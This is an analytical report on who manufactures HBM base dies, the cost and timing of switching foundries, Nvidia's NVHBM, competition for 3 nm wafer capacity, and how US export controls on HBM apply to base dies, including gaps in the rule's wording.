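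In late 2025, Zakaria put Micron's HBM4 at 9 Gb/s and its competitors' at 10 Gb/s or more, and attributed the difference to the base die. He cited the blog Irrational Analysis's view that Micron's claim of 11 Gb/s was probably misleading. He also estimated that a base die made on a memory process would reduce the bandwidth of a Chinese manufacturer's HBM by about 10%.

Micron (2026) announced in March that the 36-gigabyte version was in volume production, still with more than 2.8 TB/s. Dividing that bandwidth among 2,048 data wires gives

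2,800 gigabytes per second × 8 ÷ 2,048 = 10.9 Gb/s per wire,

which agrees with the speed Micron claims and is about 21% higher than Zakaria's figure. A footnote attributes the speed to Micron's internal tests and to confidential tests on a customer's trial hardware. Sales are better evidence. Micron has been shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin since March and increasing production about twice as fast as it did with twelve-layer HBM3E, according to a company executive's remarks summarised by S&P Global (2026). Nvidia could be accepting some stacks that run more slowly, but it is unlikely to have taken a part in volume that fell a fifth short of its requirement. On present evidence, the estimate of 9 Gb/s was too low.

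| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the base die | TSMC | Samsung | Micron |
| Base die process | 12 nm logic | 4 nm logic | in-house memory line |
| DRAM generation (10 nm class) | fifth | sixth | fifth |
| Published speed per wire | over 10 Gb/s | 11.7 Gb/s, up to 13 | over 11 Gb/s |

Micron's and SK hynix's HBM4 are the most useful to compare because both use fifth-generation DRAM and differ mainly in the base die and packaging. The published speeds show no advantage for the TSMC die, although SK hynix's figure is a minimum from September 2025 and its current parts may be faster. Samsung's HBM4 is faster than both, but it also uses newer DRAM.

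Micron's documents call the process "advanced CMOS", a vague term that covers the transistors in almost every modern chip, including DRAM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) adds that the company designs and makes the base die itself and uses "advanced metallization", meaning improved wiring layers. Wiring is one of the usual weaknesses of a memory process, so Micron may have modified its process considerably. Its success therefore does not show that an ordinary DRAM line could make a base die this fast.

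The case for a logic process rests more on power. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025) cites a Korean report that flat DRAM transistors lag behind FinFETs in energy use and signal quality as well as speed. According to ServeTheHome, Samsung argued at Hot Chips in August 2026 that advanced logic in the base die becomes essential from HBM4 onward because total power keeps rising even as efficiency improves. But Micron had by then been shipping HBM4 without advanced logic in the base die for five months, so "essential" is too strong for this generation.

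The companies' efficiency figures give Samsung's argument some support. Micron claims 2.3 times the bandwidth of its HBM3E and over 20% better power efficiency. If that means 20% less energy per bit, the stack uses about 1.8 times the power of its predecessor (2.3 × 0.8). Samsung claims a 40% improvement and up to 2.7 times the bandwidth, which by the same calculation gives roughly 1.6 times the power (2.7 × 0.6). But each company compares its new part with its own HBM3E, so a less efficient HBM3E would make the improvement look better.

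HBM4 therefore does not strictly need a logic foundry. As another possible fallback, SK hynix could design an HBM4 base die for its own memory lines, where it still makes the base dies for HBM3E. The design would have to handle twice as many data wires, and Nvidia would have to accept the result. With twelve DRAM dies to every base die, base dies would also take up about one in thirteen of SK hynix's scarce wafers, reducing its potential HBM output by close to 8%. That is a small loss compared with having no base dies. This route also interests China's CXMT, which has trouble getting access to advanced logic processes. The route may not last long, because Micron itself has chosen TSMC for HBM4E.

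Micron's base die may still be made in Taiwan. The company does not appear to have named the plant that makes it, and much of its advanced DRAM comes from Taiwan. Its first new plant in Idaho is due to produce wafers in mid-2027.

Samsung and Micron also have little spare HBM to offer SK hynix's customers. By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply. Either company could switch ordinary memory capacity to HBM, but Micron says each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of standard server memory. They would also need more of the tools that make TSVs and stack the dies. So although both companies can make HBM4 without TSMC, they could replace only part of SK hynix's output in the short term.

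### What TSMC's die costs SK hynix

The Korean newspaper Herald Business reported on 31 August 2026, citing industry sources, that TSMC's HBM4 base die costs three to four times as much as each DRAM die that SK hynix stacks on it. The dies are about the same size, so the difference must come mostly from the cost of each wafer. A logic wafer needs more layers of wiring, and SK hynix pays TSMC a profit margin on it, whereas it makes the DRAM dies itself.

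For a twelve-layer stack, the estimate puts the base die's share of the total cost of the dies between

3 ÷ (12 + 3) = 20% and 4 ÷ (12 + 4) = 25%.

Stacking and testing add to the total and reduce that share. The Korean outlet Business Post, which TrendForce also cites, estimated earlier that the TSMC die could account for up to 20% of HBM4's production cost. The two figures are consistent, but they may come from the same industry sources.

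The base die's share of the cost of the dies depends heavily on the number of layers. It would be 27% to 33% in an eight-layer stack, which some customers now prefer, and 16% to 20% in a sixteen-layer stack.

Herald Business expects the base die to become more expensive with HBM4E. SK hynix sells much of its HBM under long-term contracts, so it cannot quickly pass an increase on to customers. But a foundry that charged 20% less for the base die would reduce the total cost of the dies in a twelve-layer stack by only 4% or 5%. A single failed qualification could easily cost more than that, particularly while HBM is in such short supply. SK hynix might gain more from threatening to leave TSMC than from leaving, if the threat persuaded TSMC to lower its price.

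### The reports about Intel

Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, has been looking for large customers. Reports that it might make base dies for SK hynix date to mid-2025, when the Korean outlet the bell suggested that Intel could join TSMC as a supplier, according to TrendForce. SK hynix said that July that it had a long partnership with Intel but had not decided anything about working together on HBM4, TrendForce noted. The tests with Intel that 张 described in June 2026 involved only packaging.

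The August 2026 report in Herald Business also claimed that SK hynix was considering Intel as a second foundry for base dies, perhaps as early as HBM4E, while keeping TSMC as a supplier. The reasons it gave were lower costs, more secure supply, and the freedom to work with a wider range of AI chip companies as custom base dies become more common.

SK hynix told Herald Business that it could not confirm details of its technology plans, but that it was not considering having Intel make HBM4E base dies. TrendForce reported a less definite response, quoting the company as saying that "some of the reports are not true". Herald Business's clearer account suggests that talks about HBM4E are unlikely, but it does not rule out Intel making base dies for later generations. Neither SK hynix nor Intel appears to have announced an agreement since.

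Seok-Hee Lee's role at Intel is one good reason not to dismiss the idea. Lee, a former chief executive of SK hynix, has led Intel's packaging and contract manufacturing since June 2026, according to Sabancı University's *Prof. Seok-Hee Lee* (2026). He knows what SK hynix needs from a base die and whom to ask about it. But his appointment is weak evidence of a deal, because it would encourage rumours whether or not the companies were talking.

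An Intel base die would reduce dependence on Taiwan more than Micron's would, since Intel's logic plants are in the United States, Ireland and Israel. The United States would keep its legal power over the supply in either case, because Intel and Micron are American companies, and also if Samsung made the dies, because the foreign direct product rule can apply to it. Moving base dies away from TSMC would therefore reduce the Taiwanese government's leverage but leave most of the US government's in place.

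### What changing foundry involves

SK hynix would start with the advantage of having its own base die designers. TrendForce cites a Korean report that a company team in San Jose, California, works directly with large American customers on base dies. The team could reuse its description of what the chip does but would have to redo much of the physical design.

Each foundry has its own transistors, wire-spacing rules and library of small ready-made circuits. Software can rebuild the ordinary digital parts of a base die from a new library fairly quickly. The PHY is harder to rebuild because engineers tune its drivers and receivers to the electrical behaviour of particular transistors, and they usually make a test chip before they trust a new version at more than 10 Gb/s. The TSVs also limit the design because they must line up with those in SK hynix's existing DRAM dies, even if the new foundry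 prefers a different size or spacing. They also stress the surrounding silicon, which can alter nearby transistors.

The new foundry then needs its own masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, because it can't use another foundry's. A full set costs millions of dollars. Once the first wafers are finished, SK hynix has to test the dies, build stacks and run them hot for weeks to find early failures. The customer then tests the stacks beside its own processor, at full speed and in the final package. If a fault in the base die appears then, engineers must correct the design, order new masks for the affected layers and wait for more wafers.

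Rough estimates for each step, assuming no serious fault, are as follows.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Redesign, including a test chip for the PHY | 6–12 months |
| Masks and first wafers | 3–5 months |
| Stacking and the memory maker's own tests | 3–4 months |
| Qualification by the customer | 3–6 months |
| Increase to high volume | 3–6 months |

Together they take 18 to 33 months, though a company could overlap some of them to save time. The timelines for HBM4 were similar. SK hynix announced its agreement with TSMC in April 2024, completed development in September 2025, and reached volume production in the third quarter of 2026, at least 26 months after the agreement. Samsung reached mass production 14 to 25 months after choosing 4 nm, depending on when in 2024 it made that choice. Both companies were also developing a new generation of memory, so changing only the base die might be faster.

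Changes take time even when the foundry stays the same. After Nvidia raised its speed requirement in the third quarter of 2025, TrendForce expected HBM4 mass production no earlier than the end of the first quarter of 2026, six to nine months later, although it attributed part of the delay to changes in Nvidia's plans. A move to an unfamiliar foundry would probably take at least as long.

These times make the reported Intel plan difficult for the first HBM4E products. Semicon Leaders Asia's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Customers, Advancing Next-Generation AI Memory Development* (2026) reported that SK hynix had sent customers twelve-layer samples by June 2026, so a base die for them existed before the August report. If SK hynix started work with Intel in August, volume production would begin between early 2028 and mid-2029, after HBM4E's expected start in 2027. Intel could be ready sooner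 only if the companies had begun in 2025, when the first rumours appeared. A later custom version or the following generation would be a more realistic target.

The same delay would apply in an emergency. If SK hynix began looking for another foundry only after losing TSMC, a six-month stock of base dies would run out at least a year before the replacements arrived in volume. If it had already qualified a second foundry's die, it could order wafers at once and have new stacks in perhaps four or five months, provided the foundry had free capacity. A six-month stock would then cover most or all of the gap. Keeping a second die qualified would mean paying for a second design, a second set of masks and another round of customer tests in each generation of HBM.

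## The move to 3 nm base dies in HBM4E and Nvidia's NVHBM

TSMC, Samsung and Micron make the base dies for HBM4. For HBM4E, probably only TSMC and Samsung will, because Micron is moving its base die production to TSMC. Nvidia has announced a custom version of the memory, NVHBM, and has reportedly asked all three HBM makers, including Samsung, to use TSMC's base dies for it.

### Standard and custom HBM4E

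Standard HBM4E keeps the 2,048 data wires of HBM4 and raises the speed of each to about 12 Gb/s, for a total of 3.07 TB/s. Tom's Hardware expects memory makers can probably reuse their HBM4 base dies for it, though some may choose newer processes. Custom HBM4E puts the same DRAM dies on a custom base die. The customer can keep the standard connection and add circuits such as a cache behind it, or move the memory controller into the base die and design its own link to the processor.

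TSMC plans to make custom base dies on N3P, an improved version of its 3 nm process. At a forum in Amsterdam in November 2025, it compared N3P with its 12 nm process and with the memory processes used for HBM3E. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025) gives the figures from that comparison.

| Base die process | Operating voltage | Power efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Memory process (HBM3E) | 1.1 V | 1 |
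| TSMC N12 (HBM4) | 0.8 V | about 1.5 |
| TSMC N3P (custom HBM4E) | 0.75 V | 2 |

Moving from N12 to N3P reduces the energy per bit by about 25% (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75). Lowering the voltage from 0.8 to 0.75 volts explains only about half of that, since (0.75 ÷ 0.8)² = 0.88. The rest presumably comes from smaller transistors and shorter wires. Samsung already runs the data signals of its HBM4 at 0.75 volts on a 4 nm process, so a base die does not need 3 nm to reach that voltage.

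SK hynix reportedly plans to use TSMC's 12 nm process for mainstream servers and 3 nm process for Nvidia's best GPUs and Google's own AI processors (TPUs). An industry insider quoted in TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) expected 3 nm to account for most HBM4E base dies.

According to Chen and Wang in *TSMC reportedly set to take over base-die production in HBM4E generation*, Micron announced with its quarterly results that TSMC would make its base dies for both standard and custom HBM4E. Using TSMC for the custom dies makes sense because a memory process is poorly suited to building a controller. Using it for the standard dies is more surprising, since Micron's own HBM4 base die already runs at over 11 Gb/s, close to the 12 Gb/s of standard HBM4E. Micron may have struggled to get the extra speed at an acceptable power, or it may have found it cheaper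 to develop both versions with one foundry.

Samsung will then be the only one of the three that makes its own base dies for standard HBM4E. SK hynix and Micron together had 68% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about 56% using Bernstein's third-quarter estimate for SK hynix. If those shares hold, TSMC's base dies will be in more than half of all HBM once HBM4E replaces older generations, up from roughly a fifth to a quarter in late 2026.

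### What NVHBM moves

Nvidia announced NVHBM on 26 August 2026 as part of NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own AI processors to Nvidia's networking and server racks. The first partner is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company. Counterpoint Research, in *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), expects Amazon to use NVHBM first in its Trainium4 processor, but Amazon has not said which chip will use the memory, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*. Nvidia's own GPUs are probably the larger market. Nvidia says NVHBM is built on the technology that its future GPUs will use. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* that Nvidia has confirmed custom HBM for Feynman, a later GPU generation.

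In standard HBM4, the memory controller on the processor sends every command across the interposer. In NVHBM, the processor sends only requests, and a controller in the base die turns them into commands. Because the commands with strict timing stay inside the stack, the connection across the interposer no longer has to follow the JEDEC standard, and Nvidia replaces the wide bus with its own narrower, faster link.

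The new link frees space on the processor. Nvidia says it reduces the area of the PHY and its supporting circuits by up to 67%. That is plausible because Yogananda and Li's simulation of a similar design freed 61% of the edge that each stack occupies. Counterpoint Research considers the 67% figure the only one of Nvidia's that outsiders can check, because it follows from the number of connections.

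Nvidia's claim that a processor gains up to 25% more area for computing (or 30%, elsewhere in the same technical description) is harder to reproduce. Yogananda and Li's design frees nearly 17 square millimetres per stack. Eight stacks would free 136 square millimetres, or 8.5% of a processor with two dies of 800 square millimetres. A 25% gain on a single die of that size would require 200 square millimetres, or about twelve stacks at the same rate. Nvidia may also be counting other space around the processor, but it has not published its baseline.

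The claim that NVHBM offers up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 12 Gb/s per wire, NVHBM would reach up to about 4.0 TB/s. TrendForce reported in June that Samsung's HBM4E, which uses Samsung's own 4 nm base die, runs at 14 Gb/s and has reached 16 Gb/s in tests. Over 2,048 wires, those speeds give 3.6 and 4.1 TB/s, so the best standard stacks might come close to NVHBM or match it.

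Nvidia also promises up to 15% lower HBM power, which it says would make room for 15,000 more processors of 2,000 watts each in a one-gigawatt data centre. A gigawatt can run 500,000 such processors, so the gain is 3%. A 15% cut in HBM power would produce that gain only if HBM used about a fifth of each processor's power.

The base die has to do much more in NVHBM than in standard HBM4. Besides the controller, it needs a far faster link. If the number of data wires falls by two-thirds while bandwidth rises by 30%, each wire must carry about

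12 Gb/s × 3 × 1.3 = 47 Gb/s,

four times the speed of Samsung's current HBM4. This is only a rough estimate, because Nvidia has not published the link's width or speed. But it suggests that a memory process like Micron's could not do the job, and that even 12 nm logic would be a poor choice. Nvidia's announcement names neither a foundry nor a process. On technical grounds, Samsung's 4 nm process would seem a reasonable candidate as well as TSMC's 3 nm.

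The new design also changes which memory stacks a buyer can substitute. Nvidia designs the controller, the link and its protocol, and memory makers build the stack to order. Nvidia plans a single version of NVHBM made by several suppliers, so a customer should be able to replace one memory maker's stacks with another's after less testing than HBM4 requires. But a processor designed only for NVHBM cannot use standard HBM4E, because it lacks the controller and the JEDEC connection that standard stacks need.

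Marvell, an American chip designer, proposed the same arrangement in December 2024, according to Counterpoint Research. Nvidia's advantage is that it can find customers for it. Within days of the announcement, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion and said it would offer the technology to its customers, in a deal Nvidia backed with $3.5 billion.

### Samsung's reported agreement to use TSMC

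At first, NVHBM looked like an opportunity for Samsung's foundry. Two days after the announcement, SamMobile argued that Samsung was in a uniquely strong position because it could make the DRAM and the base die and package them in-house.

By mid-September this was less certain. 권 (2026), in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*, reported that Samsung was open to using TSMC's processes for custom base dies, depending on what customers wanted, but had not settled a contract. On the same day, Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, described reports that Samsung would use TSMC alongside its own foundry.

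In October, the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung had agreed to use TSMC's 3 nm process for NVHBM. It would be the first time the two companies had worked together on manufacturing HBM, according to Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026). According to 張's *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程* (2026), Nvidia had asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use a TSMC process for the base die and sixth-generation DRAM for the dies above it, and Samsung accepted after an internal review. Samsung still plans to use its own foundry for standard HBM and for other customers' custom versions.

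Both accounts rely on the same newspaper and its unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other. Samsung, Nvidia and TSMC do not appear to have confirmed or denied the report since. The report fits what Nvidia has said publicly about a single version from several suppliers. The reported motive is also sensible, because base dies from different foundries can perform differently even when they share a design, and Nvidia would have to test every combination. Using one process for all three suppliers would avoid much of that testing.

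Assuming the report is correct, the sources of base dies are as follows.

| Memory maker | HBM4 | Standard HBM4E | NVHBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, reportedly 12 nm for mainstream servers | TSMC, at Nvidia's request |
| Samsung | Samsung, 4 nm | Samsung, 4 nm | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Micron | Micron, memory process | TSMC | TSMC, at Nvidia's request |

A buyer of NVHBM would thus have three suppliers of DRAM but only one of base dies. An accident at the TSMC plant that makes SK hynix's HBM4 base dies would not affect Samsung's or Micron's stacks, but a similar accident at the plant that makes NVHBM base dies could stop all three companies' production of NVHBM. Nvidia would be less vulnerable to trouble at any one memory maker but more vulnerable to trouble at TSMC.

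TSMC would still depend on the memory makers. In November it rejected a report that it was considering making advanced memory for Nvidia and said it remained focused on contract chipmaking, according to Hsiao (2026) in *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*.

Nvidia's choice of process removed the alternatives, and Nvidia could reverse that choice. An unnamed source told the Seoul Economic Daily that Samsung was studying whether its own foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeded TSMC's capacity. Nvidia would then have to accept the performance differences it reportedly wants to avoid. If the two companies waited for a shortage before starting the switch, they would face most of the 18 to 33 months that changing foundries normally takes.

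Nvidia's ownership of the design could make a second foundry easier to arrange in one respect. Nvidia could order NVHBM base dies from Samsung's foundry for all three memory makers, so SK hynix would not have to reveal its own design to a competitor. But the memory makers would have to agree on a common TSV layout, or Nvidia would need a version of the base die for each.

Companies that don't use NVHBM have more options. They can buy standard HBM4E from Samsung without any part from TSMC, or ask Samsung for a custom base die made in its own foundry. SK hynix has also reportedly considered Intel for HBM4E. How much these options matter to the market depends on how quickly Nvidia moves its GPUs to NVHBM, and Nvidia has not given a date. SamMobile linked the memory to Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, but Nvidia mentioned only "future GPUs" in its announcement.

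### Plans for HBM5

Samsung intends to keep making its own base dies in the generation after HBM4E. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, five months before NVHBM, its head of memory development, Hwang Sang-jun, said that HBM5 would have a base die made on Samsung's 2 nm process (TrendForce, *Samsung Reportedly Eyes 2nm Base Die for HBM5, 1d DRAM HBM5E*, 2026). The plan shows that Samsung wants to stay independent of TSMC, but the October report suggests that it will give way when a customer as large as Nvidia asks.

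Custom base dies will continue in HBM5. Rißka reports in *HBM der Zukunft* that the three memory makers discussed custom versions and more capable base dies at the Hot Chips conference in August. Rißka thought Samsung's base die had put the company in a very good position.

Schilling's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026) reports that TSMC explained how it would manufacture base dies for HBM4E and HBM5 at an event in Munich on 24 November 2026. TSMC also plans packages with up to 24 HBM stacks for 2029, according to Elektronikpraxis' *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026). Its largest packages now hold twelve stacks.

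TSMC expects such a package to have 34 times the memory bandwidth of a 2024 package with eight HBM3 stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. It would have three times as many stacks, so each stack would have to deliver about eleven times as much bandwidth. TSMC credits its logic processes with pushing base dies well beyond 10 Gb/s per wire, a speed it calls "unheard of in traditional DRAM". Micron's HBM4 already exceeds 10 Gb/s without a logic process, so the elevenfold increase per stack is a much stronger argument for advanced logic than the speed per wire.

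### Competition for 3 nm wafers

Unlike SK hynix's current 12 nm base dies, 3 nm base dies need the same wafers as Nvidia's Rubin. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists other chips that now use the 3 nm family of processes, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3, Nvidia's Vera processor and the switches that connect them.

TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, mainly in southern Taiwan, but still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to last at least two more years. It projects that AI chips will take 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Much of that added share will come from phone makers, whose sales are weakening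 as memory prices rise.

Base dies would use a fairly small part of TSMC's 3 nm capacity. If they stay the same size as in HBM4, the base dies for five million processors a year would take 9,300 wafers a month, or 5% to 6% of that capacity in mid-2026.

They look much larger next to the processors they serve. A wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, enough for 32 processors with two dies each, whereas a wafer of base dies is enough for 55. Before losses, 100 wafers could therefore supply

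- dies for 3,200 processors, if the base dies use another process, or
- dies for about 2,000 processors together with their base dies, if both use 3 nm.

Moving the base die to 3 nm would thus cut the number of accelerators TSMC could make from a fixed supply of these wafers by more than a third. The actual loss should be smaller, because the space freed on the processor recovers some of it, memory or packaging may run short first, and TSMC can shift wafers from phone chips.

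For memory makers, the supply of 3 nm wafers is a tighter constraint than their price. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.2 billion, and 3 nm accounted for 30% of its wafer revenue, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Dividing the 3 nm revenue by the quarter's 3 nm capacity suggests an average price of roughly $24,000 per wafer, or $60 per good base die at a 90% yield. TechNode reported that TSMC might raise its 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026, which would add about $9 per die. Extra wafers would be harder to obtain. In February, TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026) described 3 nm capacity as fully booked through 2026–2027.

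The shortage also makes it harder to stockpile base dies against a halt at TSMC. At 3 nm, a half-year reserve for production of a million processors a year would take 11,200 wafers. Those wafers could instead provide the dies for about 360,000 processors. Nvidia and its suppliers would have little reason to hold such a reserve while customers are waiting for chips.

Processors may move to newer processes before custom base dies reach high volume. TSMC's 2 nm process first contributed to its wafer revenue in the second quarter, providing 3%, and is growing quickly. But overall demand is growing too, and Christopher Thomas, the president of TSMC Europe, said in Munich that AI demand could easily double again in the coming years (Rißka, *TSMC Open Innovation Platform (OIP)*).

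Samsung's foundry could ease the pressure, since every base die it makes on its 4 nm process leaves TSMC more capacity for processors. This gives Nvidia a reason to accept Samsung's base dies in NVHBM despite the extra testing. But Rißka's *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* reported that Samsung was also slow to expand its plants and that Intel postponed much of its expansion. TSMC had told shareholders in June that it would probably be unable to meet demand for AI chips for years.

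## The US control on HBM and how it treats the base die

Until the end of 2024, US law kept the best accelerators from Chinese companies but let them buy HBM, the memory that goes beside the processor. Huawei could design its own processor, have it made in China and order the HBM from Samsung. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs its export controls, closed this route with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and sellers of HBM had until 31 December to comply.

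Foundries now make many base dies, and Nvidia plans to put the memory controller on the base die too. These changes make it more important to know whether the rule covers a base die with no memory on it, and how much work a base die can do before the law treats the whole stack as a processor.

### What the rule controls

The US list of controlled goods covers advanced chips under the number 3A090. Paragraphs a and b cover processors, based on how fast they calculate. The 2024 rule added paragraph c, which covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area or, if the stack is inside a package, the package's bandwidth divided by the package's area.

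The Bureau of Industry and Security said that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the threshold. Other memory is far below it. A typical GDDR6 chip, the kind used in graphics cards, delivers 64 gigabytes per second from a package of about 168 square millimetres, or roughly 0.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

The bureau chose bandwidth density because a limit on the bandwidth of each stack would have been easy to avoid. A designer could have used twice as many stacks, each with half the area and half the bandwidth. The density of these smaller stacks would be the same, so paragraph c still covers them. Paragraph c also covers DRAM that does not follow the JEDEC standard, if its density is high enough.

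Exporters need a licence to send this memory to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, a group of 24 that includes China, Russia and Iran. They also need one to send it anywhere else if they know that the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Huawei, which cannot get around the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Officials presume that they will refuse a licence for a Chinese company and approve one for a foreign-owned company operating in China.

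Most HBM comes from South Korea, so the control would achieve little if it covered only American exports. The foreign direct product rule extends it to SK hynix and Samsung because, as CSIS explains, both companies make their chips with American equipment. They already used that equipment when they made their own base dies, so a TSMC base die gives the United States an additional but unnecessary basis for jurisdiction over an SK hynix stack.

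### The exception for slower HBM

Some HBM can still go to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers stacks with a density above 2 but below 3.3. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or certain close allies, including South Korea, so all three large HBM makers qualify.

The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant, with no distributor involved. A plant in China that also makes advanced chips cannot do the packaging. The finished product must stay below the performance limits for controlled processors, with a narrow exemption for work that a separate general licence allows.

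The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging plant. If its owner is American or from an approved country, the plant confirms in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the product to the designer. Any other plant, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside before sending the chips to the buyer. If an exporter ships 10,000 stacks and more than 100 are missing, it must stop supplying the designer and the plant until it has an explanation. If it cannot find one, it must report the shortfall within 60 days of discovering it. The bureau expected about ten such reports a year.

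Under the rule, the country-wide control begins at a density of 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit of the exception, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in its *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. CSIS mistakenly gives 3.3 as the density at which the control begins. Officials told CSIS they meant to let China buy HBM2, which dates from 2016, under strict checks, and to stop sales of anything newer.

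### Where each generation falls

The table below tests that intention using approximate areas. The areas for HBM2 and HBM3E come from common package sizes, 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres and 11 by 11 millimetres respectively. For HBM4, the table uses the 140.8 square millimetres used earlier to estimate how many base dies fit on a wafer.

| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Treatment |
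|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 at 2.0 Gb/s per wire | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | controlled, but the exception can apply |
| HBM2 at 2.4 Gb/s | 307 | 92 | 3.34 | controlled, just too fast for the exception |
| HBM3E at 9.6 Gb/s | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 | controlled, no exception |
| HBM4 at 8 Gb/s | 2,048 | 140.8 | 14.5 | controlled, no exception |

Errors in the areas would not change the result for the newer generations. An HBM3E stack would have to cover 372 square millimetres to fall below 3.3, and an HBM4 stack 621. The margin is much smaller for HBM2. The fastest HBM2 is slightly over the limit on these dimensions, so only part of that generation falls below it, while the officials' account suggests that all of it does.

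A memory maker could also design a slow stack to fit the exception. A stack the size of HBM4 would have to deliver less than 465 gigabytes per second (3.3 × 140.8), or about 1.8 Gb/s on each of its 2,048 wires, which is less than a quarter of the standard speed. The natural place for such a limit would be the base die's PHY, but if the limit were only a setting, a buyer might be able to remove it. For processors, the bureau requires exporters to rate a chip at the highest performance theoretically possible. The HBM paragraph has no such instruction, so it is unclear whether a deliberately slowed stack would count at its advertised speed or at the speed its circuits could reach.

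The instruction to use the area of the package creates a stranger problem. A single HBM3E stack in a package 25 millimetres square has a density of

1,229 ÷ 625 = 1.97,

just below the threshold. Read literally, the formula would free the stack from paragraph c because someone had put it in a large enough box. Such a product would have little honest use, since HBM needs a processor right beside it, and US law separately forbids attempts to evade export controls. But it would be safer to apply the test to any stack that a buyer could take out of its package.

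### Memory or processor

A technical note to paragraph c excludes a package that contains both HBM and logic if the package's "dominant function" is processing. For example, an Nvidia accelerator contains HBM, but the bureau controls it as a processor under paragraphs a and b.

The note then brings one combination of memory and logic back under the control, HBM "permanently affixed" to a logic chip that serves as a control interface and includes a PHY. This describes an ordinary HBM stack on its base die. Without this provision, Samsung or SK hynix could have argued that an HBM4 stack was a different kind of product, a package of memory and logic, because it has a foundry-made logic chip at the bottom.

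The US control describes the base die by what it does, not how it is made. SK hynix's 12 nm die, Samsung's 4 nm die and Micron's die from a memory process all fit that description, so HBM4 is still controlled despite the move to foundries.

### A base die with no memory on it

A bare base die seems to fall outside paragraph c. It contains no DRAM, so it is not high-bandwidth memory and has no memory bandwidth density. The heading for chipmaking machines also covers components specially designed for them, but this item's heading covers only "integrated circuits", and nothing extends paragraph c to the parts of an HBM stack. A standard base die does no calculation, so it does not count as a controlled processor either.

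Other controls may still apply. Exporters need a licence to send China the technology for developing or producing controlled HBM, and this could include the design files for a base die. The United States also restricts supplies to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. In December 2024 the bureau changed its definition of advanced DRAM to include HBM. The definition now covers anything that stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack stores about 2.0 gigabits per square millimetre (288 gigabits ÷ 140.8 mm²), about seven times the threshold. An exporter who knew that a base die was going to a plant making such memory might therefore need a licence.

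But these restrictions apply only to goods under US jurisdiction. That covers any die shipped from the United States, but it usually covers a die made in Taiwan only if one of the foreign direct product rules applies to that type of chip or that buyer. The rule for advanced chips follows the control list, which does not include the bare base die. Some buyers on the Entity List, including Huawei, face broader versions of these rules, but the version that the bureau added in December 2024 for companies involved in making advanced chips covers only manufacturing equipment.

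The Bureau of Industry and Security does not seem to have considered foundry orders for HBM parts when it wrote the rule. An older control stops a Chinese company from sending the design of an AI processor to a foreign foundry. In 2024 the bureau expressly excluded HBM technology from that control, explaining that it was meant for processors. That made sense while memory makers produced their own base dies. A month later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a different check on foundry orders, which can also apply to base dies.

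The omission matters mainly for HBM made in China. A Korean or American company that buys a bare base die will build it into a stack, and the stack is controlled. A Chinese memory maker would sell its stacks to Chinese customers, and CSIS notes that the United States does not expect Chinese companies to obey its rules inside China. The foundry that made the base die might then be the only company in the chain that Washington could influence.

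### A base die that controls or computes

Paragraph c should still cover a stack with the memory controller in its base die, as Nvidia plans for NVHBM. The controller does not calculate anything for the user, and "control interface" fits it even better than it fits the simple base die of HBM4. Nvidia's non-JEDEC link does not change this, because the paragraph also covers non-standard memory. At about 4 TB/s from a stack the size of HBM4, NVHBM would have a bandwidth density of around 28 GB/s per mm².

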